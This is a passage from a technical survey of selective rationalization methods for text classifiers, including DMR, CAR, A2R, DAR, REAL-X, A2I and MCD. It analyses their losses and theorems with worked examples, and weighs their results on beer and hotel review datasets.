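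Plyler and Chi, who invented the method, noticed that some selection mistakes do less harm than others. Suppose the selector wrongly picks the taste sentence, but the replacement is about smell, the right aspect, so the review reads "This beer smells great. It smells terrible." The review contradicts itself, but it no longer connects taste with the label, and half of its smell evidence is still correct. If all replacements concern the right aspect, each wrong selection does half as much damage, and the tolerable error rate in the example doubles to about 36%. The method therefore chooses replacements that are more likely to concern the right aspect.

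Plyler and Chi prove that the repetition converges in a simplified setting with one true and one misleading binary variable. If the first selector's error rate is below a threshold, the errors fall until the misleading variable carries no information about the label. Above the threshold, they grow until the true variable carries none. In a simulation where the true variable agreed with the label 90% of the time and the misleading one 85%, an initial error rate of 27% was low enough for the errors to fall. The proof requires the true variable to be more informative than the misleading one and each selector to have enough data to benefit from the difference.

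The method's rationales agreed better with human annotations than those of all baselines on eight datasets, six of beer and hotel reviews written by people and two generated by a large language model. This is encouraging, but the risk identified by the theorem remains, because a user without annotated rationales can't measure the first selector's error rate and so doesn't know whether repetition will correct the mistakes or reinforce them.

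### What each method must know in advance

All four methods avoid the need for environments, but each replaces it with another requirement.

| Method | Needed besides texts and labels | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-RAT | Nothing, but the labels must be discrete | The labels can stand in for the confounder |
| Causal rationalization | Nothing | The predictor reacts to a missing word as the labeller would |
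| Shortcut discovery | Marked rationales for some training texts | Selected but unmarked phrases are shortcuts |
| Iterative augmentation | A way to write passages for the opposite label | The true reason is the most informative text, and the first selector usually finds it |

These requirements matter in Chang and colleagues' three-variable example, where the smell passage and the overall verdict predict the label equally well. Inter-RAT's training loss doesn't distinguish between the two passages. Causal rationalization gives each passage on its own a value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. In iterative augmentation, neither passage has an information advantage, so the first selector's chance preference determines which one is kept.

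Shortcut discovery can distinguish the two if annotators have marked the smell passage and the initial model selects the verdict in some of the marked reviews. The information then comes from the annotators' judgement of what counts as a reason.

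## Matching the rationale to the full text in features and outputs

Human annotations are scarce, but every rationale can be compared with the text it came from. If the selected words determine the label, a classifier should respond to them much as it does to the full text. *Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a training method called DMR, which adds one loss to match the internal features of the rationale and the full text, and another to match their output probabilities. In the paper's example, a sentiment classifier that reads "this is a great movie" relies on "great movie", so the phrase and the sentence should produce similar features and outputs. DMR needs neither environments nor annotations.

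### Comparing features by their moments

The features are the numbers that the predictor computes just before its output layer, for instance after max-pooling. For each batch of N reviews, the predictor runs once on the full texts and once on the rationales, which gives every review i two feature vectors, f_i^x and f_i^z. The feature loss is

l_fm = ‖E_x − E_z‖ + Σ_{k=2}^{5} ‖C_k^x − C_k^z‖

E_x is the average of the full-text vectors, and C_k^x is their k-th central moment, the average of (f_i^x − E_x)^k computed separately for each feature. E_z and C_k^z are the same quantities for the rationales. The second central moment is the variance, the third reflects how lopsided the values are, and the fourth reflects how heavy-tailed they are. The formula assumes features between 0 and 1.

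This measure is the central moment discrepancy, from *Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning* (Zellinger, Lughofer and colleagues, 2017). They designed it for classifiers that learn from labelled texts of one kind, such as book reviews, and then classify unlabelled texts of another kind, such as reviews of kitchen appliances. Adding it to the training loss raised average accuracy over twelve such pairs from 75.2% to 79.8%. The full version includes moments of every order and products of different features, and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The practical version, which DMR uses, treats each feature separately and stops at the fifth moment. Zellinger and colleagues chose five as a rule of thumb and found that stopping anywhere from three to seven changed accuracy by less than half a percent.

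### A batch with swapped rationales

The discrepancy compares two collections of vectors and ignores which rationale belongs to which text. Suppose a batch contains two reviews, the predictor has two features, and each rationale happens to produce the features of the other review's full text:

| | Full texts | Rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Review A | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.6) |
| Review B | (0.1, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.2) |
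| Mean | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.4) |
| Second moment | (0.16, 0.04) | (0.16, 0.04) |
| Third moment | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Fourth moment | (0.0256, 0.0016) | (0.0256, 0.0016) |
| Fifth moment | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The loss is exactly zero, even though each rationale is 0.89 away from its own text. Adding more moments wouldn't help. Both columns contain the same two vectors, so even the full version of the discrepancy would be zero.

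Whether the prediction loss exposes the swap depends on the labels. If A is positive and B negative, a predictor that classifies the full texts correctly will misclassify both rationales, and the loss will be high. If both reviews are positive, the predictor can classify all four inputs correctly, so the mismatch cannot be detected from the labels or the moments. Zellinger and colleagues had to compare whole distributions because no book review corresponds to a particular kitchen review. In rationalization, each rationale corresponds to a known full text, but the feature loss does not use this pairing.

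The practical loss can also be zero when the features are related differently in the two collections, because it treats each feature separately. Suppose the full texts have the vectors (1, 1) and (0, 0) and the rationales have (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each feature has the same moments in both collections, so the loss is zero, even though the two features always occur together in the full texts and never in the rationales. Zellinger and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation guarantees a match for each feature alone, not for combinations of dependent features.

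### Learning from a full-text teacher

The output loss does compare each rationale with its own text. It uses knowledge distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher here is a full-text predictor, and the student is the ordinary predictor, which receives the rationale. If p_t(y) is the teacher's probability for label y and p̂(y) the student's, the loss is

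l_om = − Σ_y p_t(y) · log p̂(y)

If the teacher gives the true P(Y | X) and the selector chooses Z from the text alone, l_om and the usual prediction loss have the same best student. The best student under l_om outputs the average of the teacher's probabilities over all texts with the same rationale, which in this case equals P(Y | Z), the best output under the usual loss. Training with l_om can still be more stable, because the teacher's graded probabilities are less noisy than labels of zero and one.

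A real teacher can make errors, which the student then learns. In the three-variable example, the smell passage X₁ and the overall verdict X₂ each predict the label with probability 0.9. A teacher that has learned a shortcut might rely only on the verdict. If the rationale is the verdict, the student can match both the labels and the teacher by answering with 90% confidence. If the rationale is the smell passage, 90% is still the best match to the labels, but the two passages agree in only 82% of reviews, so the best match to the teacher is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. With equal weights on the two losses, the student's best prediction is halfway between these values, at 0.828.

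The selector then has a prediction loss of 0.346 nats for the smell passage and 0.325 for the verdict. Without the teacher, both would be 0.325, so output matching makes the selector favor the verdict, which is the shortcut. Full-text predictors do learn such shortcuts, as happened in the film-review test with planted punctuation.

### The total loss and the indirect path to the selector

Training has two stages. The first trains the teacher on full texts and their labels. The second trains the student predictor and the selector together, with different objectives:

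predictor: minimize l_cls + λ₃ l_fm + λ₄ l_om

selector: minimize l_cls + Ω(M)

Here l_cls is the cross-entropy on the true labels, and Ω is the usual penalty on length and fragmentation. Neither matching loss sends gradients to the selector, so if a rationale produces the wrong features, the mismatch changes the predictor's weights but has no immediate effect on which words the selector picks.

An indirect effect remains, because the gradient of l_cls reaches the selector through the predictor. The predictor's weights determine which words would lower the loss, so changing them also changes what the selector learns. In the hyphen code, suppose that every review contains a hyphen but the selector picks it only in negative reviews, which are half of the data. A feature that is 1 whenever the input contains a hyphen is then 1 for every full text but for only half of the rationales. The means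 differ by 0.5, the second moments by 0.25 and the fourth by 0.0625, for a total loss of about 0.81. The predictor can reduce this loss by responding less to hyphens. The code then predicts the label less well, so training pushes the selector more toward other words.

But the predictor can also remove the mismatch without giving up the code. It could respond to a hyphen when the hyphen stands alone and to sentiment words in a full review, making the feature 1 for half of each collection. The feature loss is then zero, and the prediction loss, which rewards the code, stays low. Spurious selection allows an even simpler solution. If the selector always picks the taste passage, a predictor that ignores everything except taste computes the same features from the full text as from the rationale. The losses don't train the student to label full texts correctly, so they don't directly encourage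 it to learn what the smell passage means.

Huang and colleagues argue that the selector still benefits, because rationale F1 measures only which words it picks and so improves only when the selection does. This is a fair point, but it means the case for DMR depends on its experiments.

### A base model that receives the label

The losses above are written for RNP, but Huang and colleagues built DMR on CAR (class-wise adversarial rationalization) because it worked particularly well in their preliminary tests. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced CAR, which is designed to find evidence for any given class, correct or not. In a review that rates a beer highly, CAR can select the praise as evidence for "positive" and a complaint as evidence for "negative".

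Each class has its own selector, which works on reviews of both classes. The selector for "positive" is trained to pick genuine evidence from positive reviews and, from negative reviews, text that could pass for such evidence. A discriminator replaces the predictor and is trained to distinguish the two kinds of rationale. Because the selector's task depends on the review's class, it receives the true label with every word during training.

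In plain RNP, a selector with this information could ignore the review and pick a comma for every positive label and a full stop for every negative one. Output matching would do little to prevent this. If the teacher predicts the label from the smell passage, its average confidence in the correct label is 82%, so with equal weights the student's confidence would be 91% instead of 100%. The selector's loss would be 0.09 nats, far below the 0.33 for the smell passage.

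CAR's defence is the competition between the two tasks. If the selector marks positive reviews with a comma, it can do the same in negative ones, so commas don't help the discriminator tell them apart. Only text that is more common in one class than in the other does. Chang and colleagues prove this for texts treated as unordered collections of independent words, so the proof doesn't cover codes that use position. The competition also doesn't prevent spurious selection, since praise for the taste is also more common in reviews with a good smell rating.

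Chang and colleagues say CAR doesn't need the true label at test time, because each selector can always run as if its own class were correct. Huang and colleagues describe CAR's rationales as based on the true label, so they gave DMR the true labels when comparing the two. When comparing DMR with INVRAT and other methods, they apparently used the teacher's predicted labels instead. In that setup, the teacher predicts a label from the whole review, the selector uses that label to choose words, and the predictor receives those words. Unselected words can therefore influence the prediction through the teacher's label.

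### Results on beer and hotel reviews

Compared with CAR, DMR improved rationale F1 on all six aspects. Both methods selected between 10% and 12% of the text.

| Aspect | CAR | DMR |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 59.9 | 64.7 |
| Beer, aroma | 40.1 | 54.3 |
| Beer, palate | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| Hotel, location | 51.7 | 53.1 |
| Hotel, service | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.2 | 33.7 |

Four of the six gains are at most 2.5 points, and the table gives no spread across runs. Longer selections may explain four or five of the 14 points gained on aroma. DMR selected 11.7% of the text for that aspect and CAR 10.3%, and in DMR's ablation the version without matching losses gained about three points of F1 for each additional percent of text in this range. CAR was also weak on aroma, scoring below plain RNP, which reached 57.3 in Chang and colleagues' experiments. DMR closed most of that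 gap but still scored below RNP.

The ablation is better evidence for the matching losses because it compares versions of the same model at similar sparsity. Each cell gives F1 for full DMR, DMR without feature matching, and DMR without either matching loss.

| Sparsity, about | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 50.6 / 48.3 / 45.2 | 35.3 / 34.7 / 33.2 | 50.3 / 49.1 / 45.3 |
| 12% | 66.1 / 63.5 / 59.6 | 56.1 / 52.6 / 50.0 | 53.6 / 50.9 / 49.8 |
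| 16% | 67.5 / 64.0 / 59.4 | 53.4 / 52.3 / 36.8 | 51.4 / 43.2 / 42.7 |
| 24% | 65.1 / 61.0 / 60.8 | 56.0 / 53.4 / 52.2 | 48.1 / 39.2 / 37.5 |

The order is the same in all twelve cells, which would be unlikely if the losses had no effect. Feature matching adds 3.4 points on average and output matching adds 3.3. Nearly 40% of the total gain from output matching comes from one cell, aroma at 16%, where the version without either loss scores far below its results at 12% and 24%. That looks like one run caught in a poor local optimum. Without this cell, the average gain from output matching is 2.2 points. Huang and colleagues didn't test feature matching without the teacher, so it is unclear whether matching the moments helps by itself.

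Two other measures of the difference between distributions worked less well than the moments on palate. F1 fell from 51.7 to 42.0 with CORAL, which compares how features vary together, and to 41.0 with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares all pairs of vectors through a similarity function. Both scores are below that of CAR, which has no feature matching, so making the feature distributions more alike is not enough to improve rationales. Tuning may have contributed, at least for MMD, since Zellinger and colleagues got competitive results with it only after searching for suitable settings.

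Huang and colleagues also compared how well a classifier does on rationales and on full texts. They report the F1 of the label predictions, which is different from rationale F1:

| Input | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales | 90.3 | 85.8 | 81.4 |
| Full texts | 91.7 | 86.2 | 80.5 |

The scores are nearly equal, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the rationales are comparable to full texts for classification. But a degenerate selection could score just as well, and that risk is greater when the selector receives a label.

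### The comparison with INVRAT

DMR also appears to beat INVRAT in eight of nine comparisons on beer reviews. Each cell gives rationale F1 for INVRAT, then DMR.

| Rationale length | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 29.3 / 48.6 | 32.4 / 36.7 | 24.9 / 43.2 |
| 20 words | 53.5 / 56.4 | 42.6 / 49.4 | 48.0 / 44.0 |
| 30 words | 60.7 / 62.9 | 53.8 / 55.1 | 33.9 / 38.4 |

The two models were trained on different data, however. Huang and colleagues copied the INVRAT scores from the original paper, whose data split was not available, and trained DMR with a different split and processing. Chang and colleagues had deliberately trained INVRAT on 10,000 reviews from the half of the data with the strongest correlations between aspects. For their main experiments, Huang and colleagues followed CAR in drawing a balanced random sample of about 27,000 to 34,000 reviews per aspect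 from the subsets that Lei and colleagues had introduced. If they used similar data here, DMR had about three times as many training reviews as INVRAT, with weaker correlations that could mislead it.

Plain RNP's scores vary widely with the set-up. For appearance, its F1 was 56.2 in the CAR experiments and 12.3 in the INVRAT experiments, where it selected slightly more text. That difference is more than twice DMR's largest lead over INVRAT. DMR's F1 for appearance at about 16% sparsity also varies, from 67.5 in the ablation to 56.4 in the comparison with INVRAT. That comparison therefore can't show whether matching removes spurious selections.

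### A2R: matching a soft and a hard selection

The method most similar to DMR's output matching is A2R (attention-to-rationale), which *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) introduced to free RNP from the local optima that arise when the predictor learns mainly from one kind of passage. A2R's selector gives each part of the text an attention weight. The highest-weighted parts form the rationale for the ordinary predictor, while a second, "soft" predictor receives the whole text with each part weighted. A matching term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the two predictors' outputs are from their average. Each predictor minimizes its own prediction loss plus this term, and the selector minimizes the same objective as the soft predictor. The matching term therefore does train the selector here, though only through the soft predictor, which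 always receives some input from the other passages. On the standard beer reviews, A2R raised rationale F1 over RNP from 65.9 to 70.0 on aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 on palate, with almost no change on appearance. When planted punctuation in the first sentence matched the label 80% of the time, RNP's F1 on palate was 0.6 and A2R's was 43.5. But when the predictor had first trained on opening sentences alone for 20 rounds, both methods scored 0.6 on palate.

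### Why matching outputs need not match inputs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* that DMR and A2R align the outputs of two predictors, which doesn't necessarily align their inputs. DMR's teacher and student are separate networks, and A2R's predictors share an encoder but have separate output layers. One predictor can therefore attach a meaning to a piece of text that the other doesn't. If the teacher reads a bad review and gives "negative" a probability of 95%, a student that has learned the hyphen code can give the same answer on seeing a hyphen. The outputs then match even though the hyphen doesn't describe the beer. As with INVRAT, a code with several tokens could also convey the level of confidence.

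Liu and colleagues add that the extra modules in these methods train together with the selector from scratch, so a bad selection can distort them too. This applies to A2R's soft predictor and to the student that computes DMR's features, but not to DMR's teacher, which is trained on full texts before selector training begins. The teacher's weakness is that it never processes the rationale. It only supplies a target for the student, and the student alone computes the rationale's features. Liu and colleagues instead use a frozen full-text predictor to classify the rationale and train the selector on the result.

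## Checking the rationale with a predictor trained on full text

The method with the frozen predictor is DAR, short for discriminatively aligned rationalization. It grew out of a test of plain RNP on hotel reviews. After ordinary training, Liu and colleagues gave RNP's predictor whole reviews instead of rationales. The predictor had classified the rationales well, but its results on full texts were very different:

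| Aspect | Share of text selected | Precision on positive full texts | Recall of positive full texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 9.0% | 92.0% | 66.4% |
| Service | 11.6% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Cleanliness | 10.8% | undefined | 0% |

The predictor classified every full review as negative for cleanliness and almost every one as negative for service. Because the two classes are equally common, its accuracy was no better than chance.

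Liu and colleagues call the underlying problem rationale shift. The selected text deviates in meaning from the full review, but the predictor still gets the label right because it has learned the deviation. The hyphen code is the extreme case, in which the rationale is pure noise. It could also produce the pattern in the table, because a predictor that treats a hyphen as a sign of a negative review will call nearly every full review negative if nearly all of them contain one.

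However, a predictor can fail on full texts even if its rationales were good. RNP's predictor trains on about a tenth of each review, chosen by the selector, so it doesn't need to learn which sentences concern service. Given the full text, it might predict the service rating wrongly because of praise for the breakfast, even if every rationale was correct. In other published runs, RNP's rationale F1 was 39.1 on service and 33.0 on cleanliness, while random selections of that length would score about 10. If the runs in the table were similar, the predictor failed on full texts even though many of the selected words were relevant.

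Liu and colleagues also trained RNP with five different settings and found that rationale F1 on service tended to be higher when the predictor was more accurate on full texts. This correlation doesn't show that improving the predictor would improve the selection, because there were only five runs and a better selector also gives the predictor better text to train on.

Their theoretical argument is weaker still. One lemma states that H(Y | X) ≤ H(Y | Z), meaning that the full text leaves no more uncertainty about the label than a rationale does. This concerns the best possible predictor for each kind of input, not how a predictor trained on one kind performs on the other. Another lemma is meant to explain why predictors fit rationales more easily than full texts. Its proof assumes that a predictor's output for a rationale is the average of its outputs for all full texts that share that rationale,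 an assumption that an ordinary neural network need not satisfy.

### DAR's objective

Training has three steps:

1. A full-text predictor f_t learns to classify whole reviews with the usual cross-entropy loss.
2. Its weights are then fixed for good.
3. The selector and the ordinary predictor f_p train together on the objective

minimize over selector and f_p: average of [ H_c(Y, f_p(Z)) + H_c(Y, f_t(Z)) + Ω(M) ]

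The middle term is the only addition to RNP. It measures how well f_t, the predictor trained on full text, predicts the true label from the rationale. It affects only the selector, because f_t is frozen and f_p doesn't appear in the term. No term compares f_t's output for the rationale with its output for the full text, despite the word "aligned" in the method's name. After training, the method uses only the selector and f_p on new texts.

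The term discourages simple codes. Suppose the smell passage predicts the label with probability 0.9, and f_t has learned this and outputs 50% for meaningless text. Selecting the smell passage then gives a loss of 0.33 nats in each of the two prediction terms, or 0.65 in total. A hyphen code that conveys the content of the smell passage also gives 0.33 nats in f_p's term, but 0.69 in f_t's, for a total of 1.02. RNP's loss would be the same for both. DMR's student, which trains alongside the selector, could learn the code too.

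Liu and colleagues compare f_t to the discriminator in adversarial learning. In a generative adversarial network, the discriminator learns to distinguish generated examples from real ones while the generator learns to fool it. DAR's frozen predictor classifies the label rather than the origin of its input, and the selector is trained to help it predict correctly. A discriminator that had to tell rationales from full reviews could go by length alone. Unlike a discriminator, f_t also finishes training before the selector starts, so a bad selector can't make it associate hyphens with the negative label. However, this also means that any mistakes f_t has learned can't be corrected.

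### Testing the proof

The main theorem states that if all the prediction losses reach their optimum, then

f_p(Z) = P(Y | X) = f_p(X)

In other words, the ordinary predictor gives the correct probabilities for both the rationale and the full text, even though it never trains on full texts. The proof begins with f_t, whose optimum on full texts is indeed P(Y | X). The next claim is that the two losses on the rationale lead to f_t(Z) = P(Y | X) and f_p(Z) = P(Y | X), and the conclusion is that f_p(X) must also equal P(Y | X).

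The claim about f_p doesn't hold in general. Minimizing cross-entropy on rationales leads a predictor to P(Y | Z), which equals P(Y | X) only if the rationale loses no information about the label. In the example with the reputable beer brand, the smell passage meets this condition because taste adds nothing once smell is known. In the three-variable example, the causal passage doesn't meet it, because learning the overall verdict changes the probability from 0.9 to 0.988 or 0.5. The causal passage is the right rationale there, but it can't reach the optimum that the theorem assumes.

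The predictor f_t has the additional problem that its weights are fixed. It can't adapt to the rationales it receives, so the selector can only search for fragments that happen to produce the right output.

A selector can also meet the condition in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose the length limit leaves room for only one passage. The selector shows the smell passage when the overall verdict agrees with it, which happens in 82% of reviews, and a hyphen in the other 18%. The ordinary predictor can then output 0.988 confidence for a smell passage and 0.5 for a hyphen, which is exactly P(Y | X). The frozen predictor outputs 0.9 and 0.5. The losses are as follows:

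| What the selector shows | Loss of f_p | Loss of f_t | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the smell passage | 0.33 nats | 0.33 nats | 0.65 nats |
| Smell passage or hyphen, depending on the verdict | 0.18 nats | 0.23 nats | 0.41 nats |

DAR's objective therefore favours the second selector. Most of that selector's rationales look sensible, but the overall verdict influences every prediction and never appears in a rationale.

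*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) constructs a code that is even harder to notice. A classifier first decides from the full text whether a review is positive. A selector then picks the three most positive words if the decision is positive and the three most negative words otherwise, and the predictor reproduces the decision from those words. The words would pass the check by DAR's frozen predictor, because they do express the predicted sentiment. But in a review with both praise and complaints, they don't show why the classifier decided as it did. The paper also describes a crude version that selects the first word for one class and the first two for the other. DAR should usually penalize this version, because opening words reveal little about sentiment.

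They show that selectors are hard to understand, but not that trained selectors develop the disguised code. When they replaced one word of a film-review sentence with a synonym, about a third of the replacements that left one model's prediction unchanged still changed its rationale. Over 70% of these changes involved words other than the replaced one. Graduate students with machine learning experience matched selections to sentences correctly in 45 of 80 cases, about as often as they would have by guessing.

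The theorem's last step also has a gap. No loss constrains f_p's output on full text, because f_p never receives full text in training. Suppose the selector selects the smell passage in every review and adds a hyphen when the passage is unfavourable. The frozen predictor can respond to the passage and f_p only to the hyphen, with both losses as low as this rationale allows. If full reviews usually contain hyphens, f_p will then classify them as negative even when the smell passage is favourable.

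In practice, DAR does better than its proof guarantees. After training on the beer and hotel datasets, f_p classified full texts well for most aspects, whereas an RNP predictor recognized no positive review of cleanliness. These results suggest that the frozen predictor usually leads the selector to text from which f_p can learn patterns that also apply to full texts.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar fragments

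DAR relies on f_t to recognize good evidence, but f_t learns from the same labels as RNP and can learn the same shortcuts, as the full-text predictor did in Chang and colleagues' planted-punctuation test. If f_t has learned a shortcut, it rewards the selector for choosing the shortcut text.

In the three-variable example, suppose f_t relies entirely on the overall verdict and outputs 50% when it receives only the smell passage. The total loss is then 1.02 nats for the smell passage and 0.65 for the verdict, a difference of 0.37. RNP alone gives both the same loss, and a teacher with the same fault creates a difference of only 0.02 nats in DMR. The frozen predictor's mistakes do more damage because it influences the selector directly. Even if f_t has learned to use both passages correctly, each has the same loss on its own, so DAR doesn't favour the cause. The main experiments use decorrelated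 beer reviews, so they provide little evidence about this problem.

Another problem is that f_t was trained on reviews of about 140 words and must now judge fragments of perhaps 15 to 25. Liu and colleagues criticize post-hoc explanation methods for a similar mismatch, since a predictor trained on full inputs often does badly when it receives only the explanation. *Breaking Free from MMI* argues that a network's internal representation of unfamiliar input tends to have a small norm, so that the input behaves like noise. This would be harmless or even useful for a lone hyphen, but if the network treats a short, relevant phrase as noise, the selector will move away from it. The response may not be neutral, either. Zheng and colleagues warn that masked text can produce arbitrary predictions, and a selector trained to lower f_t's loss may find fragments that lower it only because f_t misjudges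 them.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) addresses the mismatch by training the predictor on random subsets of the input. Its method, REAL-X, keeps each part with probability 0.5. With enough data and capacity, the predictor learns the probability of the label given any subset. The selector then learns to choose parts from which this predictor can recover the label. Because the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, it can't learn a code from them.

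A second predictor of this kind, EVAL-X, is used to detect codes in finished models. On images of handwritten digits, an existing method, L2X, reached 96.0% accuracy while selecting a single pixel per image. EVAL-X reached 11.4% from the same pixels, close to chance for ten digits, so L2X must have used the pixel's position to signal the digit. REAL-X reached 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists who compared four methods on 50 chest X-rays also ranked REAL-X's selections highest by a wide margin.

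The approach would need changes for short text rationales. Random masks keep about 70 words of a 140-word review and almost never as few as 14, so a rationale at 10% sparsity would still be unfamiliar to the predictor. Varying the share of words kept in training should help. But random masking doesn't remove shortcuts, because text that correlates with the label is still predictive when some of its words are masked. It also doesn't rule out the selector that alternates between the smell passage and a hyphen, since a predictor trained this way would still output 0.9 and 0.5.

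### Correlations created by selection

DAR discourages the selector from using codes but doesn't stop f_p from learning them. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), Liu and colleagues train the predictor itself to resist them. They target trivial patterns, which are pieces of text T that carry no information about the label in the data, so that P(Y | T) = P(Y).

For example, a full stop may occur in every review. If half of the reviews are positive and the selector picks the full stop in 60% of the positive reviews and 40% of the rest, 60% of the rationales with a full stop belong to positive reviews. Training can amplify this imbalance until the presence of a full stop in the rationale fully reveals the label.

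The paper uses a causal graph to explain where the correlation comes from. Each training step changes the selector's weights according to the selected pattern and the label, so the weights are a common effect of both. Fixing a common effect can make two independent variables dependent, and drawing rationales from one particular selector amounts to fixing its weights.

The remedy is called A2I (attack to inspection and instruction). It adds an attacker, a second selector that looks for text the predictor will misclassify. If Z_A is the attacker's selection, the two alternating objectives for binary labels are

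attacker: minimize H_c(1 − Y, f_p(Z_A))

selector and predictor: minimize H_c(Y, f_p(Z)) + H_c((0.5, 0.5), f_p(Z_A))

The attacker is trained to make the predictor output the wrong label. The last term, called the instruction, trains only the predictor to give both labels equal probability on the attacker's selection. The attacker has a sparsity penalty but no continuity penalty, because trivial patterns are often scattered.

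If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can easily reverse the prediction for a negative review by picking a full stop from it. The instruction then weakens that association. A predictor that relies on phrases such as "smells great" is harder to attack, because these phrases rarely appear in reviews that rate the smell badly.

Some reviews do contain genuine evidence for both labels, so the instruction could also make the predictor ignore real reasons. The paper analyses this case. Let p₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a favourable phrase and p₂ the share of negative reviews that do. If the selector picks the phrase in the positive reviews and the attacker picks it in the negative ones, the predictor's best output for "positive" is

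q = 1 − p₂ / (2(p₁ + p₂))

If the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, q is at least 0.75 and the predictor still classifies the phrase as positive.

But the same formula applies to a code. A full stop that occurs in every review has p₁ = p₂ = 1, so q is again 0.75. The instruction lowers the predictor's confidence in the code without eliminating it. Extending the calculation to the beer brand example gives the following losses, assuming that the attacker uses each pattern wherever it can:

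| Rationale | Loss without the attacker | Loss with the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Smell passage | 0.325 nats | 0.331 nats |
| Punctuation code for the smell passage | 0.325 nats | 0.441 nats |
| Taste passage | 0.556 nats | 0.562 nats |

With the attacker, the smell passage has a loss 0.11 nats lower than the code, whereas the two were equal before. The code still has a much lower loss than meaningless text (0.69 nats), so a selector that already uses the code could get stuck. The loss for the taste passage hardly changes, because its correlation with the label comes from the data and not from the selector. A2I therefore remedies degenerate selection but not spurious selection.

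### Results of the attack-based training

Liu and colleagues first measured how often the attacker could reverse the predictor's output on the beer reviews. It succeeded in a large majority of cases against plain RNP, and in about 50% with the instruction. They conclude that RNP's predictor had learned trivial patterns, but the high success rate could also have another cause. In a review that praises the appearance but criticizes the taste, the attacker can select the criticism of the taste, which is misleading but not trivial. They acknowledge this and argue that the instruction is useful here too, because it teaches the predictor to ignore other aspects.

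Measuring the effect on rationales is a more direct test. The table gives rationale F1 for RNP and FR, each without and with A2I. FR's selector and predictor share an encoder. The beer data are decorrelated.

| Aspect | Sparsity, about | RNP | RNP with A2I | FR | FR with A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 10% | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer, appearance | 20% | 72.1 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 82.7 |
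| Beer, appearance | 30% | 65.7 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| Beer, aroma | 10% | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer, aroma | 20% | 49.8 | 54.5 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 30% | 52.0 | 57.0 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| Beer, palate | 10% | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Beer, palate | 20% | 58.8 | 59.7 | 51.7 | 53.7 |
| Beer, palate | 30% | 41.5 | 43.7 | 40.1 | 44.2 |
| Hotel, location | 10% | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
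| Hotel, service | 10% | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 10% | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

A2I improves F1 in all 24 comparisons. On beer reviews, it adds an average of 4.4 points for RNP and 3.0 for FR. With a BERT encoder, it also improves FR on all three beer aspects, by 2.4 to 7.2 points.

All text experiments used a single random seed, so the size of any one gain is uncertain. Liu and colleagues argue that consistent improvement across so many settings rules out chance. The consistency does make an average benefit likely, but several settings use the same reviews and differ only in sparsity, so they aren't independent tests. Gains on two graph datasets, averaged over five seeds, were 1.4 to 3.6 points, each smaller than the baseline's standard deviation across seeds.

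## Conditional dependence as the selection criterion

DAR and A2I keep RNP's prediction loss in the selector's objective. MCD and MRD replace it with criteria based on the causal-graph property that, once the cause of the label is known, the rest of the text gives no further information about the label. MCD trains the selector to find a rationale given which the unselected text adds no information about the label, and MRD trains it to find words whose removal makes the label harder to predict.

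### Reading independence off a causal graph

The property comes from d-separation, a rule for finding out from the arrows of a causal graph which variables are independent. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Knowing a variable on the path can block the path or open it, depending on how the arrows meet there:

- In a chain, A → B → C, knowing B blocks the path. An example is brand → smell passage → smell label. For someone who has read the smell passage, the brand is no further help in guessing the label.
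- In a fork, A ← B → C, knowing B also blocks the path. An example is taste passage ← brand → smell passage.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, the path stays closed until someone learns B or one of its effects. Suppose that smell and appearance are unrelated, and a beer wins a prize if at least one of them is good. Among prize winners, a beer that smells bad must look good.

A set of variables d-separates two other variables if it blocks every path between them. The two variables are then conditionally independent given the set.

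In the beer brand example, the only path from the taste passage to the smell label is taste ← brand → smell → label. The smell passage lies in the middle of a chain, so selecting it blocks the path. After a favourable smell passage, the label is therefore positive with probability 0.9, whatever the taste passage contains. Selecting the taste passage instead leaves the arrow from smell to label open, so after a favourable taste passage the probability is still either 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the smell passage.

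### MCD and its theorem

In 2023, Liu and colleagues based a criterion on this property and called it minimum conditional dependence, or MCD. Let X₋Z be the text that the selector leaves out. MCD chooses the rationale Z for which the label depends as little as possible on X₋Z once Z is known. There is no dependence at all if Y ⊥ X₋Z | Z. Since Z and X₋Z together make up the full text X, this is the same as P(Y | Z) = P(Y | X). The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a rationale is from this ideal:

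minimize over Z: average of D_KL( P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | Z) )

The supporting theorem states that a rationale contains all the direct causes of the label if and only if it d-separates the unselected text from the label. One half of the proof, that a d-separating rationale contains every direct cause, needs no special assumption. If the rationale omits a direct cause, the arrow from that cause to the label is a path with no intermediate node to block it.

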